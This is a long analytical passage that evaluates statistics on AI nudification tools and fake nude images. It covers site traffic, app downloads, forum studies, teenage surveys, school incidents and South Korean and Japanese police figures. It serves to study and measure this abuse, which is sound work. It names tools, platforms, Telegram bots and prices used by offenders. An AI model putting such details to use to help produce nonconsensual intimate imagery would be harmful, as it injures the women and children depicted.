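Graphika, a social network analysis company, produced an early and widely quoted measure of use. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported it as 24 million people visiting undressing websites in September 2023. ISD describes the same figure as unique visitors to 34 providers, but unique visitors are not quite the same as people. Traffic companies generally estimate visitors from devices or browsers, so someone who uses both a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. Someone who visits two of the sites can also be counted twice.

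Indicator's figure of 18.5 million visitors to its 85 sites has been reported as a six-month total, a monthly total and a monthly figure for each site. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* gives it as a six-month total. Indicator's later *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the top sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 per cent from six months earlier, which suggests that the 18.5 million is a monthly total for all 85 sites.

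The figure of 18.5 million is almost certainly the average number of monthly visitors to all 85 sites together. This fits with ten of the leading sites having about 10 million visits between them, or about half the traffic. If 18.5 million were the figure for each site, the 85 sites would have had almost 1.6 billion visitors a month, which is impossible given the traffic to the leading sites. If it were a six-month total, all 85 sites would have had only about 3 million visitors a month, which could be true only if visitors came back several times a month.

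| Sites counted | Period | Monthly figure |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | September 2023 | 24 million visitors |
| 85 | Six months, probably to May 2025 | 18.5 million visitors |
| 10 of the leading sites | October 2025 | More than 10 million visits |
| 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million visitors |
| 10 busiest of the 181 | December 2025 to February 2026 | About 54 million visits |

The fall and later doubling in the visitor figures should not be read as a change in use. The two counts of ten leading sites are only a few months apart but differ by a factor of five, which is far too much for ordinary growth. They probably cover different kinds of site. Indicator tracks nudification websites, while ISD also included face-swappers, image editors, video generators and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, so many of its 40.1 million visitors may have come for something harmless.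 ISD's count also covers the weeks when sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok were in the news, which may have sent curious people to such sites.

Indicator's count for the same ten sites is the best evidence of a trend. It rose 4 per cent, which suggests that use was roughly steady in 2025. Traffic to individual sites changed much more. One of the best-known had 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its monthly average for the six months to May.

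Revenue is closer to a measure of actual use than visitor counts are, since someone who pays has usually done more than look. Thred reports Indicator's estimate that the 85 sites earn about $36 million a year, or $3 million a month. ISD found that monthly subscriptions typically cost $10 to $20. If every customer paid for one subscription, the sites would have 150,000 to 300,000 paying customers a month, or about one in every 60 to 120 visitors. This calculation is rough, because the revenue figure is an outsider's estimate and some of the money may come from resellers. It also leaves out people who made only free images. Still, it suggests that most visitors buy nothing, and that counting all 18.5 million of them as offenders would greatly overstate the number of offenders.

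Even a precise number of customers would not give the number of victims. One customer may upload a single photo of a former partner, while another uploads photos of a whole year group at school. Some photos will be of the users themselves or of people who consented, although nothing in the sites' design suggests that this is common. Nineteen of the 20 websites that Gibson and colleagues examined specialised in undressing women.

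### App downloads

App downloads give by far the largest usage figures. The analytics company AppMagic estimates that the 135 apps the 13-year-old's accounts could reach had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. That is about two downloads for every three people alive, so the total cannot be the number of people who wanted to undress someone.

The Tech Transparency Project's search method helps explain its download total. Because the stores blocked the most explicit search terms, most of the remaining searches were for ordinary photo and video editing, and the first results for those tend to be popular, general-purpose apps. If one of these apps will undress a person on request, the project counts all of its downloads, including those by people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos. It counts all of the app's revenue too, and the revenue total is about a hundred times Indicator's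 annual estimate for the 85 websites.

Gangwar mentions an earlier 2026 count that found about 38 apps with 483 million downloads in total. By October, the number of apps counted had risen less than fourfold, but their downloads had risen more than elevenfold. The average app on the later list had about three times as many downloads, so the later search probably included larger and more general products. The two totals are therefore not evidence of an elevenfold rise in abuse.

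The download total in the face-swap audit depends heavily on how one app was classed. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to* (2026) relays Indicator's report that the unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store. That total excludes the most popular app in the study, which had over 100 million installations on Android. Daffalla and colleagues classed it as partially safe because it rejected three of the four pairs of images. If they had classed it as unsafe, the total would have been at least about 160 million.

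These figures are useful because they show how many people already have a capable tool on their phone. To discover it, they need only realise what the app can do. A change of intention or a tip from a friend could turn an innocent user into an offender without a new download or any other trace in the data. Only the companies that run the apps could say how many users have tried to misuse them.

Download and web traffic figures also leave out some users. ISD found at least 36 nudification bots on Telegram, which people use inside the messaging app, and other people run open-weight models on their own computers. The totals therefore omit some of the most active offenders, even though they are far too high as counts of offenders.

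### Private targets and images made on request

Forum posts give more direct evidence of the abuse, because researchers can see the images and sometimes the requests for them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* followed a 4chan board for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, covering 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files. Software identified 24,105 of the files as synthetic intimate imagery, about a third of them videos.

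The study found that 55.8 per cent of targets were private individuals, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research, and describes this as a significant shift. Much of the gap must come from the choice of site, because the earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets.

Private individuals may also not be the majority, because the software that separated them from celebrities mislabelled 12 of 100 test images. If every error had labelled a celebrity as a private individual, the true share of private individuals would be about 44 per cent.

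The requests are stronger evidence. The researchers found 16,876 posts that asked for an image, and 74.75 per cent of these named or showed a private individual. Even if the same error rate applied and every error inflated the share, it would stay above 60 per cent. Requests also show more directly what users want, because finished images partly depend on what the makers were willing or able to produce.

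It is less clear that people's wishes have changed. In 2020, 70 per cent of those who answered the Telegram bot's poll already said they wanted to target private individuals. The poll and the forum study covered different people and asked different things, but their results are very close. A simpler explanation is that tools once needed many photos of the target, which made celebrities easier to target, and most now need only one.

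Two details in the forum study fit this explanation. Users share many SDXL models personalised to particular celebrities, and SDXL accounted for 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images but only 18.2 per cent of other images. Users can make videos from a single photo, and 60 per cent of videos showed private individuals, compared with 53 per cent of still images. Easier tools seem to have let offenders reach a group of victims they already wanted to target.

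Many people who ask for these images never use a nudification tool. They post a photo and wait for someone with the skills and equipment to do the work, often for free. Face-matching software found a response to 22.6 per cent of requests, and the true rate is probably higher because the software misses unclear faces. The rate was only slightly lower for private individuals than for celebrities. Requesters need no technical skill, but the result is uncertain and the request is public.

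Some people still ask strangers for fakes that an app will make for 31 cents, perhaps because they don't know about the apps, can't pay or want better quality. Others want an audience. ISD analysed 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms and found that people often wanted to humiliate or control the woman in the picture as well as to get sexual gratification. One person wanted to post a fake in a woman's group chat while she was vulnerable. Those who fulfilled requests said they enjoyed the admiration. A private app provides neither an audience nor admiration, so forums and apps are only partial substitutes.

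On the 4chan board, 61 users who posted under a name and shared at least five items each were responsible for 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total. The most active posted 780, about 19 a day. The true concentration is unknown, because 91 per cent of posts were anonymous and the same users may have written some of them. Even so, the number of people who make images is a poor measure of how many people cause someone to be depicted. A survey that asked people only whether they had made an image could miss everyone who had asked somebody else to make one.

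These makers also influence what others ask for. They started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most active maker opened a new thread. Some makers accepted only requests targeting private individuals, and some asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester. The makers may have chosen to post when the board was busy, so the timing does not prove that they created the demand. But a reliable supplier plausibly encourages requests from people who would not otherwise have bothered.

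Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to make images. *It Takes a Forum* studied such teaching in 282,154 comments on 4chan from June to November 2025. It linked 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator to "educators", people who share guides, recommend tools and help when something goes wrong. But someone who has already decided to make images is likely to look for help, so the figure does not show how many of these newcomers would have given up without a teacher.

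## Surveys of who has made or suffered fake nudes

Researchers can use surveys to estimate what share of a population has made a fake nude or appeared in one, which they cannot learn from traffic figures or forum posts. But the results vary widely. The share of US teenagers who say they have made a sexual image with AI is 1 or 2 per cent in two surveys, 8 per cent in a third and 55 per cent in a fourth. Part of the gap arises because some surveys counted only images of other people, while others included images of the teenagers themselves. The rest probably depends on who agreed to answer and how carefully they did so.

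### What the surveys asked

Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, asked the most precise questions. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, including 724 under 18, in September and October 2024. Thorn defined deepfake nudes as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person, made with technology, and then asked, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" It also asked whether, as far as respondents knew, anyone had ever made such images of them. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports how 657 teenagers answered the same two questions in November and December 2025.

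The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation, asks about events at school instead. For its *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), CDT asked 1,316 high-school students whether, in the past school year, they had heard of anyone sharing a deepfake of a person associated with their school without permission. Students who had heard of one then classified it as harmless, offensive or sexual. A year later, CDT's *Hand in Hand* reported the same measure for 1,030 students.

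For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families on media, asked 1,314 teenagers a broader question in autumn 2025: "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) asked 557 US teenagers in January 2025 how often they had used nudification tools and how often others had used such tools on their photos. The five possible answers ran from "never" to "on a regular basis".

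UNICEF worked with Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, to study 11 countries outside the United States. It announced its estimate of the number of victims in February 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Have made a sexual image with AI | Know of one of themselves | Know or have heard of a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 aged 13–17 | 1%, of someone else | 6% | 10% know a victim; 7% know someone who made one of a minor |
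| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 aged 13–17 | 2%, of someone else | 4% | 7% have seen one of another child |
| CDT, summer 2024 | 1,316 high-school students | – | – | 15% heard of a sexual deepfake at school |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, summer 2025 | 1,030 high-school students | – | – | 12% heard of a sexual deepfake at school |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 aged 13–17 | 8%, of anyone, real or invented | About 5% | 13% know someone who made one |
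| Steel, January 2025 | 557 aged 13–17 | 55%, of themselves | 36%, made without consent | – |
| UNICEF, announced 2026 | Children in 11 countries | – | About 4% in some countries, in the past year | – |

### How many teenagers make them

The 8 per cent that Common Sense Media found (11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls) covers much more than fake nudes of classmates, because the definition included invented characters, the teenagers themselves and people in revealing clothing. Of 231 teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51 per cent said it showed fictional characters, 36 per cent peers, friends or other people they knew, 27 per cent current or former partners and 22 per cent themselves.

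If the same shares hold for the makers alone, about 3 per cent of all teenagers had made a sexual image of a friend or peer. Including images of partners would raise this to at most 5 per cent, and some of those partners may have consented. Both figures are higher than the 1 or 2 per cent in Thorn's surveys, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

Thorn asked about "technology" rather than AI specifically, and when it asked people who had made fake nudes what they had used, some named general image editors such as Photoshop. Thorn's figure may therefore include a few people who could have made the same image in 2015.

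In the 2024 survey, 24 of the 1,200 respondents said they had made a fake nude of someone else. That is too few for reliable percentages, but few other makers have been asked how they started. Most had depicted an adult, about a third a minor, and 74 per cent someone female. Their reasons included curiosity, arousal, a dare and revenge on a bully. Someone acting on a dare would probably not spend 40 hours learning to edit photos first, so these accounts fit the idea that many people make fake nudes only because it takes little effort.

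Seventy-one per cent of the makers said they had found their tools through social media, and 53 per cent through search engines. Social media may therefore matter much more than its small share of visits in ISD's traffic estimates suggests.

Some respondents who had made fake nudes will have denied it. In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents thought it was illegal for a minor to make a fake nude of another minor, and the younger ones needed a parent or guardian's consent to take part. Thorn promised anonymity, but nobody knows how many respondents believed it. If half of those who had made fake nudes lied, the true rate among teenagers would be 2 to 4 per cent. The question also misses people who asked someone else to make the image.

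### How many know of a fake nude of themselves

The estimates for victims agree more closely. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 6 per cent of those under 18 and 8 per cent of those aged 18 to 20 said someone had made a fake nude of them. A year later, the figure for teenagers under 18 was 4 per cent. Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen AI sexual content whether any of it showed them, and 11 per cent said yes, which is about 5 per cent of the whole sample. Some of these teenagers may have made the image themselves.

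UNICEF says that at least 1.2 million children in the 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF USA traces this figure to a survey within a larger study called Disrupting Harm. The figure must be an estimate scaled up from a sample, since no survey interviews 1.2 million victims. It also depends on how many children live in the countries chosen, so percentages are more useful for comparison. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25, the same as Thorn's latest figure for the United States. But UNICEF counted only the past year, while Thorn counted any time in the teenager's life, so the annual rate in those countries was probably higher than the American rate.

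All of these figures leave out victims who do not know the image exists. That group could be large, because victims cannot report an image that its maker has kept private. The true share of teenagers who appear in a fake nude could therefore be well above 6 per cent, and surveys of victims cannot measure the difference.

Other errors inflate the figures. In late 2025, 5 per cent of boys and 2 per cent of girls told Thorn that someone had made a fake nude of them. In 2024, the rate was 10 per cent among boys aged 13 and 14 and 4 per cent among girls of the same age. These results conflict with nearly all other evidence, which shows that the abuse overwhelmingly targets women and girls. Among students who told CDT they had heard of a sexual deepfake at school, 51 per cent said the cases more often involved girls or women and 14 per cent said boys or men.

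Boys could truthfully report more because they may make fakes of one another as jokes and show them to the person in the picture, while girls may not see the fakes that circulate of them. But careless or joking answers could produce the same result, because when the real rate is low, a few bad answers can make up much of the total. Thorn let respondents answer yes, no or prefer not to say. If 3 per cent of them picked an answer at random, 1 per cent of the sample would say yes, the same share that admitted to making a fake nude in 2024.

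In Thorn's 2025 results, 3 per cent of girls and 1 per cent of boys said they had made a fake nude of someone else, the reverse of the pattern that Common Sense Media found in the same season. With roughly 330 of each sex surveyed, those percentages represent about ten girls and three boys. Thorn's totals are reasonable as rough magnitudes, but the differences between boys and girls are again based on too few people to be reliable.

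### Why Steel's figures are so much higher

In Steel's survey, 55 per cent of respondents had used a nudification tool, and they had used it on a picture of themselves. Forty-four per cent had shared such a picture. Thirty-six per cent said someone had made a nudified image of them without their consent, six to nine times the share in Thorn's surveys.

These rates are hard to reconcile with what teenagers said a few months earlier. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 8 per cent of teenagers knew someone who had made a fake nude of themselves while under 18. If 55 per cent of teenagers had made one, a teenager who knew the truth about just two others would have an 80 per cent chance of knowing someone who had. Only 13 per cent of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had ever shared a sexual picture of themselves. Some people may find it easier to share a fake picture of their body than a real one, but it is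 unlikely that three times as many people share fake ones.

One likely cause is who took part. Steel, like Thorn in its annual survey, used an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up to answer surveys for rewards. A probability sample instead draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so researchers can calculate how far the result might be from the truth. Quotas can make an opt-in panel match the population in age, sex and region, but they cannot ensure that the families who agree to a survey about naked images are like those who refuse.

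In Steel's survey, 9,098 parents saw the consent form, which included a copy of the questions, and 967 agreed, or about one in nine. If no teenager in the other families had ever been a victim, the rate across all the families would be about 4 per cent, the same as in Thorn's latest survey, instead of 36. That is an extreme case, and the real bias is surely smaller, but it shows how little can be learned from the sample about families who declined.

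The ages that people gave are another reason for caution. Of the 936 people who agreed to start the survey, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, even though the panel company had selected them as teenagers. With a mismatch of more than a quarter, either the company's records are poor or some parents were answering in their child's place. Steel excluded these 264, but anyone else in the wrong age group who gave an acceptable age would have stayed in.

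The answer scale also inflates the effect of carelessness. Four of the five options counted as having done something at least once, so a person clicking at random had an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a "yes". About two in five respondents would have had to click at random to raise a true rate of 6 per cent to 36 per cent. That is implausible because the survey included an attention check and removed people who answered too quickly or in a fixed pattern. Random clicking could explain some of the excess, but probably not most of it.

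Finally, Steel found no significant difference between teenagers who answered alone and the roughly one-fifth who had a parent or someone else with them. One would expect teenagers to admit less with a parent in the room, so this is a reason for doubt, but only a mild one, because the strict statistical test may have missed a modest difference.

Steel describes the results on victims as a lower bound, because the survey left out images made by adults. They would be a lower bound if the 557 teenagers were typical, but so few families agreed to take part that the true rate could easily be far below 36 per cent. The 4 to 6 per cent from the other surveys is a better estimate of how many US teenagers know of a fake nude of themselves.

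### Knowing someone who has done it

Questions about acquaintances avoid asking anyone to confess, but they measure something else. Suppose that 1 pupil in 1,000 has made a fake nude, and that each pupil would hear about it if any of 100 peers had done so. The chance that none of the 100 has is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90.5 per cent. The other 9.5 per cent of pupils can truthfully say they know someone who did it, which is 95 times the rate of offending. In general, if a share *p* of people are offenders and each person would know about *k* others:

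Share who know an offender = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The value of *k* is unknown. The survey would also give an answer of about 10 per cent if 1 pupil in 100 were an offender and each pupil knew about only ten others. The result fits both cases, although one has ten times as many offenders as the other.

Thorn's 2024 data show this effect. About 2 per cent of respondents had made a fake nude, and roughly a third of those had depicted a minor, so about 0.7 per cent admitted making one of a minor. Ten times as many, 7 per cent, knew someone who had made one while under 18. The formula reproduces this gap if each young person would know whether any of about ten others had made one. Concealment could also explain the gap, if many of the makers respondents knew would have denied it themselves.

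The figures for victims are also consistent with each other. Only 37 per cent of the 45 teenage victims in that survey had told friends they knew offline. If teenagers learn about victims only in this way, and only from five close friends, a victim rate of 6 per cent would mean that about 11 per cent of teenagers know a victim. Thorn found 10 per cent. This check relies on very small numbers, but it makes the 6 per cent figure more believable.

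Headlines are often imprecise about what teenagers knew. Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) includes in its total people who found out that others were sharing a fake nude of them. The share who knew someone who had a fake nude made of them by another person was 1 in 10. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) covers Thorn's 2023 survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, in which 11 per cent believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children and another 10 per cent preferred not to say. Such beliefs may rest on rumour, and Thorn later raised the possibility that young people misjudge how often their peers do this.

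For school surveys, *k* can be as large as the school, so a single image that everyone talks about can lead a thousand students to answer yes. Fifteen per cent of the 15.3 million students in US public high schools is about 2.3 million, but 2,300 cases would be enough to produce that figure if each became known to all 1,000 students at a different school. If most cases reached only a few friends, the number of cases would be far higher. CDT's results for teachers suggest that school size matters, as 17 per cent of those at larger schools had heard of a sexual deepfake, compared with 4 per cent at smaller ones. This difference could appear even if the risk to each student were the same everywhere, because larger schools have more possible offenders and victims.

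CDT's larger figure of 40 per cent covers deepfakes of every type, including harmless joke videos or a fake recording of a head teacher making racist remarks, so it is not an estimate of synthetic intimate imagery.

### Whether the rates are changing

Only two sets of results repeat a question closely enough to show a trend, and each spans a single year. Between autumn 2024 and late 2025, the share of teenagers who told Thorn that someone had made a fake nude of them fell from 6 to 4 per cent. Even if both samples had been random, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. Chance could also explain the rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the share who admitted making one.

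In the Center for Democracy & Technology's surveys, the share who had heard of a sexual deepfake at school fell from 15 to 12 per cent among students and from 11 to 8 per cent among teachers, but rose from 7 to 10 per cent among parents. Each change is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. Students and teachers are closer to events at school than parents are, so the fall deserves somewhat more weight. The share may have risen among parents because news of older cases had reached them.

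Even the fall among students may have little to do with AI. The share who had heard of someone sharing a real intimate image without consent also fell, from 31 to 26 per cent. In Thorn's annual survey, the share of teenagers reporting any kind of online sexual interaction fell six points to 34 per cent in 2025. Either young people became somewhat safer online in general, or the later samples included fewer young people who run into these problems. Neither series shows a rapid rise in fake nudes during 2025, which is consistent with the nearly flat traffic to the leading nudification websites.

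A rapid rise could have happened before these surveys asked about AI-made nudes. Thorn has surveyed young people every year since 2019, but its first result on the subject dates from 2023, and CDT's first figure covers the school year that began that autumn, when one-click apps were already available. Neither series has a baseline from before 2022, so neither can show how many teenagers made fake nudes when doing so still required skill or a bot that produced rough images.

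The later surveys limit how large the absolute increase can have been. If 2 per cent of teenagers have ever made a fake nude of someone else, easier tools cannot have added more than 2 per cent of teenagers to the number of makers, or perhaps 5 per cent after allowing for denial and for Common Sense Media's higher figure. The surveys don't limit the relative increase, because they began too late to measure the earlier rate. Two per cent could be twice that rate or a hundred times it.

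## School incidents and what they show about offenders

Thorn found only 24 people who admitted making a fake nude, too few to describe offenders as a group. News reports and police figures cover many more cases and often give the suspect's age and relationship to the victim, but they include only cases that someone noticed and reported.

### The worldwide count

In April 2026, WIRED and Indicator published a map of school cases since 2023. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* reports 88 incidents in 28 countries, affecting more than 640 children. WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* rounds this to about 90 schools and over 600 pupils.

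The two publications looked for publicly reported cases with specific details, such as the school's location and the possible number of victims. Most of the coverage they found was in English. A case would be missing if the school or the police handled it privately, if no news outlet covered it, or if the coverage was too vague. Many of the articles don't say how many victims there were, so some cases on the map may add nothing to the victim total.

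WIRED counts nearly 30 cases in North America, more than 20 in Europe, more than 10 in South America and about a dozen in Australia and East Asia combined. The last figure is far too low. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a South Korean provincial institute, cites an Education Ministry count of 588 pupil victims between January and 6 September 2024. South Korean schools therefore reported nearly as many victims in eight months as WIRED's map shows for the whole world over about three years. The regional totals probably reflect where English-speaking journalists work more than where pupils make fake nudes.

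### What individual cases show

On the morning of 26 August 2025, girls at a middle school in Louisiana told a guidance counsellor that fake nudes of them were circulating. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reported the case for the Associated Press in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*. Pupils were sharing the images on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, and the principal doubted that the images existed. That afternoon, a 13-year-old victim attacked a boy on the school bus after seeing him show the images to a friend.

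The school district expelled the girl. Investigators eventually found fake nudes of eight pupils and two adults, and the sheriff's department charged two boys with ten counts each of spreading AI-made images. Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025) quotes the local sheriff as saying that AI lets anyone make such pictures with "little to no training or experience". He was describing the technology, and neither article says which tool the boys used or how long the images took to make.

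Police elsewhere have sometimes identified the tool. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes police reports about a US high school where pupils used AI to "undress" about seven classmates in photos from those classmates' Instagram accounts, and administrators failed to report it. In a Florida case, police reports showed that children had made the images with an app, and officers arrested them under a state law on altered sexual images.

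Japanese police learned of 114 cases in 2025 in which someone had used AI or similar tools to make sexual images of a child, and could identify the tool in only 26. 生活安全局人身安全・少年課's *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), a review from the National Police Agency's juvenile division, summarises a few of the cases. In one, a middle-school boy used generative AI to make sexual images from photos that girls had posted online, then sold them to other boys. In another, a high-school boy sent photos of a girl to a man who made sexual images for money. The man then posted the images online with the boy's agreement. Neither boy needed technical skill, though in the second case this was only because someone else made the images.

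In May 2026, a South Korean high-school pupil allegedly made and shared sexual deepfakes of three classmates. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026) reports that police found evidence on the pupil's phone and sent the case to prosecutors, and that a school committee ordered the pupil to change schools. The next month, a German school called the police about two pupils, according to News4teachers' *Schüler produzieren und verbreiten KI-Nacktbilder von Mitschülerinnen* (2026).

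All these accounts fit the idea that pupils with no technical background can now make fake nudes of people they know, but they are weaker evidence that pupils could not do so before. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus*, describes an Australian school captain who was 16 when classmates spread a fake nude of her, about three years earlier. Someone had taken a bikini photo from her Instagram account and removed the clothing with a tool meant for skin blemishes. The result was so crude that she expected nobody to believe it, yet some classmates reacted as though it were real, and the bullying grew worse. A bad fake meant to humiliate a classmate may do nearly as much harm as a good one, so the gain from AI depends partly on what the offender wants the image for.

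### South Korean police figures

South Korea probably has the best official figures on offenders. It made sexual deepfakes a separate offence in 2020, so police can count them separately. The table's police figures on reports come from The Korea Times (2024) and 백 and 박. Its figures on suspects come from NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), The Straits Times' *Deepfake sex crimes increasing among teens in South Korea* (2024) and The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The last row is from The Korea Herald.

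| Period | Reports to police | People caught | Teenagers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | – | 65% |
| 2022 | 160 | – | – |
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 91 (76%) |
| 2024 | 964, to October | 573, to November | 463 (81%) |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | About 1,450 | 895 (62%) |

Part of the jump in 2024 is due to publicity and policing. That August, the public learned of Telegram rooms where members shared fake nudes of people they knew. One room, with nearly 227,000 members, had bots that made a fake nude immediately. The first two images were free, and each one after that cost $0.49. Police then began a crackdown, and reports rose from 1.85 to 6.98 a day. The rise was so sudden that it is much more likely that victims reported more than that the abuse nearly quadrupled within weeks.

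Even so, 1.85 reports a day was already nearly four times the 2023 rate. Either the abuse was growing before the crackdown, or an earlier scandal at Seoul National University had encouraged victims to report it.

From October 2024, the law also covered making fakes without intending to share them, and keeping or viewing such images. The last row therefore includes acts that were not crimes in 2023.

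Japan's figures were much flatter, with 110 cases in 2024 and 114 in 2025, but they may have risen sharply since. OECD's *Japan Sees Surge in AI-Generated Sexual Deepfake Images Targeting Minors* (2026) reports 123 cases in a single half-year, more than double the previous year. This AI-written summary dates them to the first half of 2024, which cannot be right if that whole year had 110. It was published in August 2026, so the correct period is probably the first half of 2026.

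### How many offenders are teenagers

WIRED found that teenage boys were allegedly responsible in nearly all the cases on its map. The map covers only school incidents, which almost guarantees this result, because a man who makes fake nudes of his colleagues would not appear on it. The Korean police figures are not limited to schools, and teenagers are still the majority in every period with an available percentage.

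Police may catch teenagers more easily than adults, though, because a victim can often name a classmate but not a stranger on Telegram. NPR reports that police made arrests in only 48 per cent of deepfake cases in 2023. If adults were responsible for every unsolved case that year, and each case had the same number of offenders, the teenage share would fall from 76 per cent to about 36 per cent. Teenagers would still be a large group, but this estimate covers only reported cases, and their true share among all offenders could be lower still.

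The fall in teenagers' share of those caught, from 81 to 62 per cent, is another sign that the 2024 figure overstated their share of offenders. That year's scandal centred on schools, so pupils were more likely to report one another. Between 2023 and the twelve months to October 2025, the number of adults caught rose from 29 to about 550, while the number of teenagers rose about tenfold. Adults may have been making, keeping or watching deepfakes all along without being caught.

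The suspects' ages are also indirect evidence of their skill. In the first 11 months of 2024, 94 of the suspects were between 10 and 13 years old. Some children that age can edit photos well, but 94 of them probably would not have made realistic fakes by hand. Japanese police, whose figures cover only child victims, found that classmates or other pupils at the same school were responsible in 65 of the 114 cases in 2025. That is three-quarters of the cases in which police knew the relationship between offender and victim. Some young offenders target people they don't know, such as a 15-year-old in The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) who targeted celebrities.

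### New offenders or more productive ones

Easier tools seem to have added to the harm in two ways: people who would never otherwise have made fake nudes started making them, and people who already made them made more.

The Korean figures support the first explanation for much of the increase. The number of people caught rose about twelvefold between 2023 and the year to October 2025. If the same offenders had just made more images, the number of victims would have grown without so many new suspects. The wider law and the crackdown must explain some of the rise, but the police also describe suspects with little determination. In The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026), a police team leader says that many young suspects seemed to treat the images as entertainment to share with friends. Suspects have a reason to play down their intentions,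 but some of the makers in Thorn's survey, who answered anonymously, also mentioned curiosity or a dare.

Individual cases show how much one person can now do. Two pupils in Pennsylvania admitted to offences involving images and videos of 60 girls, and a juvenile court gave them 60 hours of community service. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation* mentions another incident with 46 victims. Making 60 fakes by hand, at several minutes each, would take a skilled editor about a working day and a beginner far longer.

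A harder problem is that a new deepfake offender may not be a new sex offender. The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) reports that police accused 1,224 teenagers of image-based sex crimes in 2023 and 1,372 in 2024. These totals include secret filming as well as deepfakes. Over the same year, the number of teenage deepfake suspects rose from 91 to 548. If the figures are comparable, the other image-based crimes must have fallen:

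| Teenage suspects | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 91 | 548 | +457 |
| Other image-based sex crimes | 1,133 | 824 | −309 |
| Total | 1,224 | 1,372 | +148 |

On the most sceptical reading, about two-thirds of the additional deepfake offenders would otherwise have committed a different image-based crime, such as filming someone secretly. The total also grew by no more than in some earlier years. But the fall in other image-based crimes may have come from police moving their limited staff to deepfakes, and they may also have classified some cases differently after the scandal.

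The number of cybersex crime suspects of all ages did rise by 48 per cent in the following period, from 2,406 to 3,557, although the wider law was in force by then. The number of people who make fake nudes has almost certainly grown. It is less clear how much the number who commit sexual offences with images has grown, which is the figure that matters for marginal risk.

Korea's figures do not allow a comparison with the years before AI, because they begin in 2021, nearly two years after the first one-click bot appeared on Telegram. Teenagers already made up 65 per cent of suspects in 2021, so if they replaced an older, more technical group, they did so before the records begin.

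### Why 640 victims and 1.2 million can both be right

UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million child victims is nearly 1,900 times the number on the map. The estimate covers victims of any offender in 11 countries over one year, while the map covers school incidents in 28 countries over about three years. But most of the gap probably comes from victims whose cases never reached the news.

A victim who knows about the image appears in the map's total only if they tell an adult, the adult reports it to the school or the police, and the school or police believe the report. A news outlet must then cover the case, and the article must include enough detail for the researchers to count it. If, for illustration, 22 per cent of cases passed each of these five steps, about 620 of 1.2 million victims would remain, so a gap this large can arise without any single step failing almost every time.

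Cases fail at several of these steps. In Louisiana the principal did not believe the girls, and administrators at the high school 404 Media described told nobody. Survey data in Banerji (2026), *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, show that many educators know little about the risk of deepfakes. Even official bodies learn of different sets of cases. South Korea's national support centre for victims helped 1,807 people with deepfakes or similar edited images in 2024, according to 백 and 박, nearly twice the number of reports that police had received by October.

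The cases that reach the news are also unusual. The Louisiana case drew attention because the district expelled a victim and her father spoke to reporters. The New York Times' *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (2024) covers a dispute in Westfield, New Jersey, where a mother accused the high school of making an incident "vanish into thin air". The district replied that it had opened an investigation and notified the police immediately. Journalists would have much less to report if a school handled a case quickly and to the family's satisfaction, so press accounts probably exaggerate how often schools respond badly.

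The same steps make the map a poor measure of change over time. If the share of victims who told an adult rose from 22 to 44 per cent, the number of known victims would double even if the number of fake nudes stayed the same.

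## Hotline data and its counting problems

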